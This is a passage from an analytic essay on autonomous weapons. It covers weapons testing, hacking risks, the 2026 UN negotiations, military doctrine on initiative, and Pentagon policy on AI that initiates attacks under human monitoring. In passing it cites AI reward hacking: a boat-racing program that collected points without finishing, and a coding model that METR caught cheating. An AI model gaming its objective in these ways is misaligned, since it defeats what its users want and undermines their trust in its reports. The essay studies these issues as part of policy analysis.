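Simulation lowers the price, perhaps to a few cents per trial, and developers can run millions of trials overnight. The results depend on how accurately the simulator represents real conditions. If nobody has modelled glare, no simulated trial will reveal a failure caused by glare. Testers can check the simulator by repeating some trials on a range, but the rule of three also applies to this comparison. If the simulated and real results agree in all 300 repeated trials, testers have shown only that the two differ less than about 1 per cent of the time. That limit is 100 times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so it is too high to support a claim of that rate.

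An army that updates its software every six weeks would spend about $1.3 billion a year if it repeated $150 million of trials each time. In practice it would probably rerun a fixed set of old cases and add some new ones for whatever had changed. This catches many mistakes, but developers may gradually tune the software to the fixed set, and retraining a network can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. The UN expert group's draft of December 2025 (GGE on LAWS) similarly asks states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This means someone has to judge which modifications are significant before the tests are complete.

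The United States has reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic weapons tests. The Pentagon said that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but the office's job is to provide an assessment from people who, unlike the services, have no stake in acquiring the weapons.

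### Better judgment and more bugs

Instead of restricting where a weapon is used, designers could try to give it software good enough for a city. Klincewicz argues that this would create a different danger, because software that can pick out what is relevant and recognise what its sensors detect will be enormously complex, and more complex programs tend to have more bugs. Attackers can use some bugs to take control. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program receives more data than it reserved memory for, and the computer may carry out commands that an attacker has hidden in the excess.

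Klincewicz is less worried about accidents, because he expects developers to find and remove the bugs that cause them. That expectation is too optimistic, given how many trials it takes to find a fault that appears once in 10,000 missions. His main concern is that criminals or terrorists could hijack a weapon. He points out that militants in Iraq recorded the video feeds of American Predator drones, and that attackers have at some point compromised almost every part of the military's computer infrastructure. A Pentagon directive requires weapons to both avoid unintended attacks and resist tampering, and he thinks meeting the first requirement makes the second very hard to meet.

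He concludes that militaries should never deploy such weapons. In a note, however, he concedes that he assumes hacked weapons would do more harm than soldiers who break the rules, and that this assumption needs a more rigorous defence. The conclusion doesn't follow without an estimate of how often hijackings would succeed.

One proposed defence against hacking is to cut the weapon's communications. Klincewicz argues that such a weapon would be useful only where little changes, such as in a desert or on open water, because nobody could correct it after launch. This restriction amounts to an operational design domain, though he reaches it from concerns about security. He does not account for a military that would use a disconnected weapon in a city anyway, as Russia appears to have done in Zaporizhzhia. With the link cut, an enemy can still place misleading objects in front of the camera or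 tamper with the software before launch.

Engineers can also place a small program between the complex software and the trigger that only blocks attacks outside a set area, after a set time or beyond a set number. Because this program is short, engineers could check it far more thoroughly than a neural network, in some cases with a mathematical proof. DARPA tried related methods in a programme that began in 2012. Its contractors rebuilt the software of an uncrewed helicopter, and a team of hackers who had been given access to one part of the system failed to reach the flight controls. The blocking program would limit the damage from a hijacking, but a hijacker could still choose a wrong target inside the permitted area, and false navigation signals could make the weapon appear to be inside that area when it was not.

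### Limits on targets, area and time

Diplomats have proposed making very similar limits law. The December 2025 draft calls on states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make on its own. It also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. States are also to ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, including by learning during use.

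Limiting how long a weapon is active, and over what area, reduces the chance that something unexpected happens. Suppose a commander has checked that an area is empty, and civilian vehicles enter it at random, on average once every ten hours. If the weapon is active for half an hour, the chance that a vehicle arrives is about 5 per cent. Over a full day it is about 91 per cent. A larger area will usually have more arrivals per hour.

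A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage when something goes wrong. If 20 weapons share a flaw and each can attack three times before a person has to reactivate it, the flaw can cause at most 60 wrongful attacks before someone has a chance to notice. The cap partly answers Scharre's worry that identical weapons could fail together, but it works only if the person checks the results before reactivating the weapons.

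The restriction on targets may matter most. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object whoever is driving it, but other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being targets before the weapon arrives. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers.

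Under this rule, a gas station would be off limits to an autonomous weapon, and it would be clear that the strike on Zaporizhzhia broke the rule without examining the Molniya's software. The rule offers less protection against inaccurate records. The target data for Minab listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which would probably have counted as military by nature.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Wood offers a possible counterexample in which a commander sends an autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench, within a narrow area and for a short time. He argues that artillery crews may shell a trench without making new judgments between shells, so the same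 rule should arguably apply to drones.

The comparison fails at close range. The law protects a soldier whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as surrendering. Gunners several kilometres away usually can't see him, but a drone flying along the trench has a camera pointed at him. If its software can recognise raised hands, the drone has to hold fire. If it can't, the commander has knowingly sent a weapon that cannot recognise surrender into a place where surrender is likely. Wood's limits protect civilians but not surrendering soldiers.

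### The negotiations of 2026

By the summer of 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction to objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the expert group on 1 September, urged states to keep the remaining limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. The chair's revised wording omitted the limit on the number of engagements, and the ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking for it to be restored.

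The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that session, shows how general the limits already were. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that they set no maximum area or time and reflected what militaries already do with any weapon. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional. Canada replied, in effect, that they should be optional, since the right measures depend on the circumstances.

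Singapore opposed a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout an operation. Its delegate said that in air defence a threat may arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a fair objection to constant supervision, but not to limits on area, time and targets, because people set those beforehand. The ICRC's position was that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself at every moment.

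The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the text still required control and human judgment and included measures for exercising them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of control. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey had said that it understood the text to create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

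The Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations beforehand. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

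A binding treaty remains possible because the expert group may recommend that the instrument become a protocol to the convention. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, also pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. That level of support would matter if supporters negotiated outside the convention, as states did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, but the militaries that build the most autonomous weapons could then stay out.

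Until at least 2028, each military will decide for itself how large an area and how long a mission to allow. The ICRC holds that existing law already requires commanders to anticipate and limit the effects of their weapons, so sending out an autonomous weapon with no limits may be illegal. Without agreed figures, though, a court could only decide whether an area was too large after an attack had gone wrong.

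## Military doctrine on judgment and uncertainty

Long before autonomous weapons existed, armies sent people into situations that nobody could fully describe to them. Military doctrine, the official guidance on how a force plans and fights, includes methods for coping with this uncertainty. Many of these methods depend on subordinates who can tell when an order no longer makes sense, which supports the case against autonomous weapons. But armed forces also want to act faster than their enemies, and American planners now give that as a reason to let machines act first.

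### Friction and plans

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, gave the classic account of why wars depart from plans in *On War*, published in 1832 after his death. He called the cause friction. One of his examples is a traveller who expects to finish the day's journey in a few hours, but finds no fresh horses at the next station, then meets a bad road and nightfall, and is finally glad to find any lodging. Ordinary problems like these add up. If moving a battalion to a river takes 20 steps, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of going to plan, the chance that all 20 do is only about 36 per cent (0.95^20).

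Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts equipment failures, human errors and enemy actions as sources of friction. The enemy is the hardest of these to plan for. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, quotes Clausewitz's remark that in war "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". A designer can measure how often an engine fails, but an enemy can study the designer's plans and choose the worst moment to act.

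Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the wars of the 1860s and 1870–71, concluded that no plan of operations extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. His staff still worked out in detail how railways would carry the army to the French frontier in 1870, because they controlled the trains, though not what the French would do. A military that follows Moltke might be comfortable letting software manage transport schedules but not direct a battle.

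Clausewitz and Moltke were writing about human commanders, so friction is a reason to expect omissions from people as well as machines. It supports step 4 of the argument against autonomous weapons, that a machine will sometimes leave out something that matters, but not step 5, that a person would have caught it. Clausewitz believed that some commanders had a genius for grasping a confused situation at a glance. But few of the thousands of officers an army needs have that ability, so a weapon should be compared with the ordinary lieutenant who would otherwise make the decision.

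### The bridge and the ford

The Prussian army responded to friction by telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version, mission command, which NATO has adopted as its overall philosophy of command. The US Army's 2019 publication on the subject, ADP 6-0, likewise calls for subordinates to make decisions suited to the situation. In practice, Western armies differ considerably in how much freedom they give subordinates.

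Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended outcome, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. *Warfighting*, a US Marine Corps manual from 1997, treats the reason for a task as more important than the task itself, because events can make the task obsolete while the reason still holds.

Suppose a captain with three platoons has orders to hold a bridge until 6 p.m. The order states the purpose, which is to keep the enemy on the far bank while the rest of the brigade withdraws. At 2 p.m. a scout reports enemy vehicles crossing at a ford four kilometres upstream.

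The captain can infer that the order rested on an unwritten assumption that the enemy could cross only at the bridge. That assumption was false, so holding the bridge will not be enough to protect the withdrawal. But the ford crossing may be a feint to draw her away. She also has to guess at things the order left out. She could blow up the bridge and take everyone to the ford, but the brigade may need the bridge for a counterattack. She could call for artillery fire on the ford, but villagers may be fleeing across it.

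Assume that one platoon has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the enemy's main force at either crossing, two platoons have a 70 per cent chance, and three have a 90 per cent chance. The captain's overall chance of stopping the main force then depends on how likely she thinks it is that the main force is at the ford:

| | 60% likely to be at the ford | 80% likely to be at the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all three platoons at the bridge | 36% | 18% |
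| Send two to the ford | 58% | 64% |
| Send all three to the ford | 54% | 72% |

Keeping the whole company at the bridge is the worst choice in both columns, though it follows the order most literally.

### What a machine would need to infer

A system given only the order would check whether the enemy had taken the bridge. It would record a complete success at six o'clock, even though the enemy was already behind it. OpenAI's boat-racing program failed in the same way when it collected points without finishing the race.

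Adding the purpose to the order would help only if the system also received news of the ford, which a camera on the bridge would not provide. Given the scout's written report, a current language model could probably work out that holding the bridge no longer serves the purpose. But military textbooks contain many similar examples, so a good answer would be weak evidence of how the model would handle a less familiar problem. The model would also need to know what the platoons can do and recognise unstated limits, such as sparing the villagers.

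Finally, the machine would need permission to leave the bridge. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use to explain mission command, treats initiative as a duty. Yet Schraagen and the UN expert group's draft of December 2025 would keep weapons from changing their missions on their own. There is good reason for this restriction, since a machine that could decide its real task was at the ford might also decide it was in the next village. But the restriction makes weapons predictable by removing the freedom that armies rely on when a plan fails. That loss is the best support doctrine gives step 5, at least where orders often go out of date.

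Designers could let the weapon use its initiative only to hold fire or report a problem. That would protect the villagers, but someone else would have to stop the vehicles at the ford.

Hepworth and colleagues think militaries should move from controlling machines to commanding them. They object that "meaningful human control", the standard many campaigners favour, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. Under mission command, a leader instead sets the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome. They say machines can satisfy several of the principles of mission command in some contexts and roles but not in others.

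Trust is one of the harder principles to apply. In Australian doctrine it depends on competence in the assigned task. A brigade commander can get to know a captain over months of exercises, including how she behaves when an order stops making sense. Testers could do something similar by giving a machine 500 invented missions, half with a false assumption, and counting how often it departed from its orders when it should and when it shouldn't. They would also have to check its reasons, because departing from instructions isn't always disciplined initiative. The coding model that METR caught cheating, for example, also departed from what its users wanted.

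### A checklist and a few questions

To help officers identify what might matter, the US Army teaches them to work through mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and support available, time available, and civil considerations, abbreviated as METT-TC. At the river, "terrain" should prompt the captain to ask where else vehicles can cross. "Time" covers how long her platoons would need to reach the ford, and "civil considerations" includes the villagers.

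A commander can use the six headings to decide where to look, but she still has to find the facts and judge which of them could affect the decision. Under "terrain", for example, she might write down the depth of a ford, the slope of its banks or last night's rain. A programmer could quickly give a machine the same headings, but finding the facts and judging their relevance is almost all of the work.

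The Army has also had to extend the checklist, which once ended with time. It added civil considerations around the turn of the century and, in 2022, informational considerations, such as how people will learn of an operation and interpret it. Commanders had thought about civilians before the checklist included them, but the Army evidently decided that officers needed the reminder. After two centuries of experience, the Army had not settled on a final list of categories, and listing every relevant fact would be harder still.

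Commanders narrow the search further by naming a few critical information requirements, facts about the enemy or their own forces that would change a decision they expect to make. The brigade commander might ask to hear at once if the enemy moves vehicles upstream, or when the last battalion has withdrawn. Commanders keep the list short because a staff that treats 200 facts as critical will struggle to give any of them priority. Like satisficing, this is a way to decide when nobody can examine everything.

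Part of this is easy to automate. Palantir's software already lets users write rules that trigger alerts, and a rule about vehicles moving upstream would be simple to write if a sensor covered the road. The difficulty is with facts that nobody thought to request. The Army's 2003 manual on command and control, FM 6-0, called these "exceptional information", meaning information that would have been on the commander's list if anyone had foreseen the need for it. Staff had to recognise it and pass it on without being asked.

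So the Army leaves the list open and relies on people to notice what is missing from it. A fixed set of alert rules cannot do that, though a language model that reads every incoming report might. Its developers would have to balance missed warnings against false alarms, as people do. What people notice may also not be passed on, as happened with the American analyst's note about the school in Minab.

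### Cheaper prediction

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. They describe machine learning as a cheap way to make predictions, which use data to fill in missing information. A prediction is useful only to someone who has good data and has judged which outcomes matter and by how much. When a product becomes cheaper, demand usually rises for the things people use with it, as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink. Cheaper prediction should therefore make data and judgment more valuable.

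In the captain's problem, for example, suppose software analyses drone video and raises her estimate that the main force is at the ford from 60 to 80 per cent. According to the table, she should now send all three platoons there. Assume that she will lose the bridge if she leaves it undefended, and that one platoon can always beat off a feint. If she leaves one platoon behind, she keeps the bridge with a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 88 per cent, but her chance of stopping the main force falls from 72 to 64 per cent. Leaving a platoon is therefore the better choice if keeping the bridge is worth more than 8/88, or about 9 per cent, of what stopping the main force is worth. She cannot learn the bridge's relative worth from better video, because it depends on what the brigade plans to do next.

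Goldfarb and Lindsay think automation works best when the data are good and the judgment is clear, and they warn against premature automation when the judgment seems clear but the data are poor. The strike on the school in Minab shows why, although people approved it. Attacking a Revolutionary Guard base on the first day of a war with Iran was an easy decision for the planners, but it depended on the building being part of a base.

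Their argument shows that judgment matters, but not that anyone has to exercise it during an attack. The brigade commander could write in the order that keeping the bridge is worth a fifth as much as stopping the main force, and software could apply that figure at two o'clock. If 1,000 drones used the same figure, the commander's judgment would be more valuable, but nobody would be deciding on individual attacks. The argument supports critics better when nobody could have stated the judgment in advance, for example because the commander had never heard of the ford.

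Software could also learn to predict the judgments themselves from a commander's past decisions. Its predictions would be most reliable for choices that commanders make every day. A captain may choose between a bridge and a ford only once in her career, which would leave the software little to learn from.

### Speed and the decision cycle

Many officers learn to think about speed through the OODA loop, which the American fighter pilot John Boyd developed. A pilot observes, orients himself, decides and acts, then starts again. According to Ogîgău-Neamțiu, whoever completes the cycle faster can create situations that the opponent can't understand or counter in time. That seems to favour machines, which can complete a cycle in milliseconds.

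Johnson argues that this reading leaves out orientation, the most important step. For Boyd, orienting meant making sense of observations using experience, culture and current circumstances, and it determined what a person noticed. The captain observes "vehicles at the ford" and, by orienting, concludes that "the order no longer protects the brigade". A machine that is fast at the other steps but can't orient in this way could keep guarding the wrong crossing, however often it repeats the loop.

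Johnson also points out that mission command already makes an army faster, because subordinates who know the purpose don't have to wait for instructions. If the captain needs 40 minutes to reach brigade headquarters and get an answer, acting on the commander's intent saves that time without new software. Boyd added that the quick rhythm of lower units must fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones, or the force loses cohesion. Very fast weapons could make this harder, since a battle might end before the brigade commander knew it had begun.

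More broadly, he argues that limiting AI to small tactical decisions won't contain its effects, because those decisions can have strategic consequences. The false report about the Chinese ship, which began when one analyst used a chatbot, is a good later example.

Johnson is less convincing when he treats machines as incapable of understanding. He writes that people, unlike machines, can reason from an odd fact to its best explanation, which is how the captain would come to suspect a feint. He published the article in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Language models now routinely suggest explanations of this kind, and the important question is how often they are right. Johnson acknowledges that human intuition produces biases and blind spots. He says only that people have "a sporting chance" of judging well in the chaos of war, and he gives no figures for people or machines.

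Ogîgău-Neamțiu makes the narrower claim that AI performs well when outcomes are certain or their probabilities are known, and badly under uncertainty. His evidence comes from other writers' work, since much of the data from real operations is secret. He observes that a capable enemy deliberately breaks any pattern the other side has learned to predict. This can also mislead experienced officers, who often decide by matching a situation to ones they remember, even when it differs subtly.

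### What "appropriate" means

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Under the directive, the design of these weapons must let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

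Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. This flexibility is useful because a crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to act, while a staff planning an attack on a building may have weeks. But "appropriate" has the same weakness as "reasonable" in the laws of war, since one official could take it to require that a person check every target, and another could take it to require only that a person switch the weapon on.

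In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed requirements for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. They include supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of target (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A drone with no antenna, like the Molniya, could hardly meet the first two. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide some of the error rates that both sides of the debate lack.

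These rules would give a person the means to intervene, but they don't specify what that person should consider. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* similarly criticizes the bill for not detailing what human judgment would look like. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when the article appeared. It's hard to see how legislators could list everything an officer ought to consider, because they would face the same problem as the designers.

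President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to issue it and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need updating rather than replacing.

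The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, while keeping commanders accountable. It also requires AI systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is demanding because engineers usually have little evidence about how a weapon performs outside those conditions. Officials must submit standard testing methods within 120 days, but no method can cover every condition outside the intended ones.

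### AI that acts first

The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects a change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

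With the change, an attack would go ahead unless someone stopped it. If a person has to start an attack, an officer who is busy, uneasy or out of contact can prevent it by doing nothing, whereas if the AI starts it and a person monitors it, the same officer has to notice a problem and stop the machine in time. Something only a person would notice, such as the glare in Scherer's story, would then protect people only if the monitor thought of it before the weapon fired.

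The new chapter covers some of the dangers. It says that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that relying on AI exclusively raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This account of current practice is compatible with the chapter, which describes the future.

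The document also gives AI the role of corroborating information by comparing data from several platforms. Several targeting experts hoped for something similar and suggested automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. Here the speed of software allows more caution, because it can check a thousand records in the time a person takes to check a few.

The argument for automation based on speed is strongest when the enemy sets the pace. A crew facing a missile cannot get more time, and if the only alternative is no defence, a machine may be better even if it does not account for everything relevant. The argument is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. The attackers' own timetable caused the hurry before the strike on Minab. Targets such as mobile launchers fall between these extremes because they may leave while an officer is still checking.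 A commander could allow more automation for launchers than for buildings, within whatever limits on area and duration the law requires.

The Pentagon's enthusiasm for speed has kept growing. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

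The Pentagon is not expanding its oversight of AI to match. The Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by two-thirds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. By February, the division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten positions, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.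 Monitoring a system's performance over time is also different from watching a particular attack, but a plan for AI to act under human monitoring needs both.

### Ninety seconds

America's allies use different words for the human role. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares their wording in a 2026 article. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO requires appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. Australia adopted a policy on military AI in March 2026 but, according to the article, has not yet published the standard a commander must meet when AI recommends a target.

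The article describes a hypothetical Australian commander in a coalition headquarters at 2:47 a.m. A partner country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. Analysts the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander approves the strike, and it goes well. But no procedure exists for the decision, so the commander has to invent one on the spot.

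This case makes it hard to argue that keeping a person in charge settles the matter. The commander has general knowledge that the model may lack, but knows less about this target than the analysts do and cannot review 16 hours of work in a minute and a half. Under mission command, leaders trust subordinates because of experience with them, but this commander has no such experience with the model or the analysts.

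The article suggests several procedures for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each in turn. A similar habit might have exposed the chatbot's part in the report about the Chinese ship. In another, the legal officer asks five questions. The first four are about specific matters, such as whether the target can be confirmed as lawful without relying on the AI, and the fifth is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?"

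That question lets the commander raise something that the people who wrote the first four questions did not foresee. Software could ask a language model the same question and get an answer almost at once. Either way, the answer can change the decision only if there is time to act on it. A commander who asks whether anyone has checked for a school needs either someone who can find out or the authority to let the 90 seconds run out.

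## Machines compared with human commanders

Step 5 of the argument against autonomous weapons is that a person in the machine's place would notice what the machine missed often enough to make a difference. This depends on how well both people and software decide in practice. The captain who works out that the enemy is crossing at the ford makes step 5 seem likely, but real captains are sometimes exhausted, frightened or mistaken.

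### The soldier critics imagine

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on his decisions. He takes an example from Human Rights Watch in which a soldier comes across children playing with toy guns and a mother who is afraid for them. Human Rights Watch thinks a person could recognise the fear and the game, and a machine would be more likely to attack.

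Heller replies that the soldier has to read the mother's face correctly, see that the children are playing, infer that they are taking no part in the fighting, and lower his weapon in time. If he had an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, he would spare the children only about two times in three (0.9^4). Heller then makes the scene more realistic by supposing that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die.

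The research he cites is discouraging. In one study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. In another, anxious police officers shot almost 20 per cent of surrendering suspects, nearly twice the rate of calmer officers. Training may not help much, since experienced naval officers showed the same biases as trainees when judging the threat from incoming aircraft in a simulator.

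Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, had made a similar case in 2010. He expected robots to behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating them.

Arkin's standard is the right one for testing step 5, because it compares machines with the people who would otherwise do the job. But neither he nor Heller shows that machines meet it. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that Heller compares flawed people with an imagined, perfectly rational machine. They want him to use the record of actual systems, with their poor data and narrow testing. The studies Heller describes show that people often make mistakes, but none of them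 tests software in the same way.

He is also too optimistic when he writes that recognising surrender involves little more than recognising objects. A soldier with raised hands may be surrendering or climbing out of a trench. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that many states accept that training a system to recognise wounded or surrendering people is still difficult. She adds that there are no good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong, so a machine's error rate cannot be compared with a human one.

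An army could produce some of those statistics by putting soldiers and software through the same staged scenes. If soldiers attacked wrongly in 2 per cent of scenes and the software in 1 per cent, each would need about 2,300 scenes to give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is far fewer than the 30,000 trials needed to show that a weapon goes wrong less than once in 10,000. But the soldiers would know that nobody was really shooting at them, so they would probably make fewer mistakes than they would in combat.

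### Rare mistakes and identical copies

Software with a lower average error rate than human soldiers could still kill more civilians. Suppose that soldiers make 20 mistakes in 1,000 attacks and each mistake kills two civilians, for a total of 40 deaths. Software makes only 10 mistakes in the same number of attacks. Nine of them kill two civilians each, but in the tenth the software mistakes a wedding procession for a military column and kills 60 people. The total is 78 deaths, almost twice as many as the soldiers caused.

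Critics worry particularly about mistakes that no person would make. These are harder to guard against than ordinary mistakes, though no worse for their victims. Civilians know roughly how to behave near nervous soldiers, for example by stopping at a checkpoint and showing their hands, but they can't know which patterns a program has learned to associate with a threat. An enemy who discovers one of those patterns can also use it to trigger the mistake on purpose in every copy of the weapon.

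People also do terrible things that no software fault would cause. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Arkin's robots would presumably not have carried out the killings. But the massacre also supports the critics, because a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw what was happening, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. People in the same army can disagree about the same scene, but copies of one program will agree unless their inputs differ. An army could use several different programs to check one another, but programs trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

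### Three decisions by people

Individual cases can't show how often people catch what machines miss, but they do show which input decided the outcome and who had it.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Arab News recounts that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, broke procedure by not reporting the alert as a genuine attack. He thought a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

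Petrov's decision depended most on his idea of what a nuclear attack would look like, which no satellite could have detected and the software evidently did not use. This is an especially clear example of step 5. With hindsight, a designer could have written a rule to treat warnings of small attacks as doubtful, and a current language model would probably suggest the same reasoning, if only because so many people have written about Petrov. The reasoning was also less secure than it sounds, because Soviet leaders at the time feared a surprise attack by a small number of missiles aimed at their command posts.

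Petrov did not think that every officer would have done the same. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC's Russian Service. If most of his colleagues would have passed the alert on, the typical officer would have made the mistake that Petrov is famous for avoiding. His superiors might still have caught it, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war.

In the second case, the machine had better information than the people. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The main source, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who writes that the ship's Aegis combat system worked as designed and that later analysis found its sensor data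 accurate. The airliner had climbed above 13,000 feet, but one of the ship's crew reported that it was descending, and three others supported him.

The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than five minutes to decide about the aircraft. He decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was losing altitude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, he judged the plane a threat because of the crew's mistaken readings.

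Software that took the altitude straight from Aegis would not have made that error, but it might still have fired. The chairman doubted that the altitude report was decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. The plane had left an airfield that the Iranian military also used, 27 minutes after any scheduled departure. It was flying directly towards the ship and did not answer warnings. The crew had also picked up a signal that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from another aircraft. Aegis could not identify aircraft types. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, but nobody on the ship could confirm it in time, although the airfield's control tower presumably could have. The chairman had reasons to defend his captain, and he placed most of the blame on Iran, but his list of what the crew could not resolve is still useful.

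Investigators could not explain the altitude error. One possible explanation, from an account reproduced by Moore County Airport in *Today in Aviation History*, is that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American jet that was descending. If so, Rogers asked about the wrong aircraft and got a correct answer. The account is second-hand, but it illustrates Bo's argument that many errors are made by people and machines together, so counting them as either human or machine errors can be misleading.

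The third case involves no advanced software. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers.

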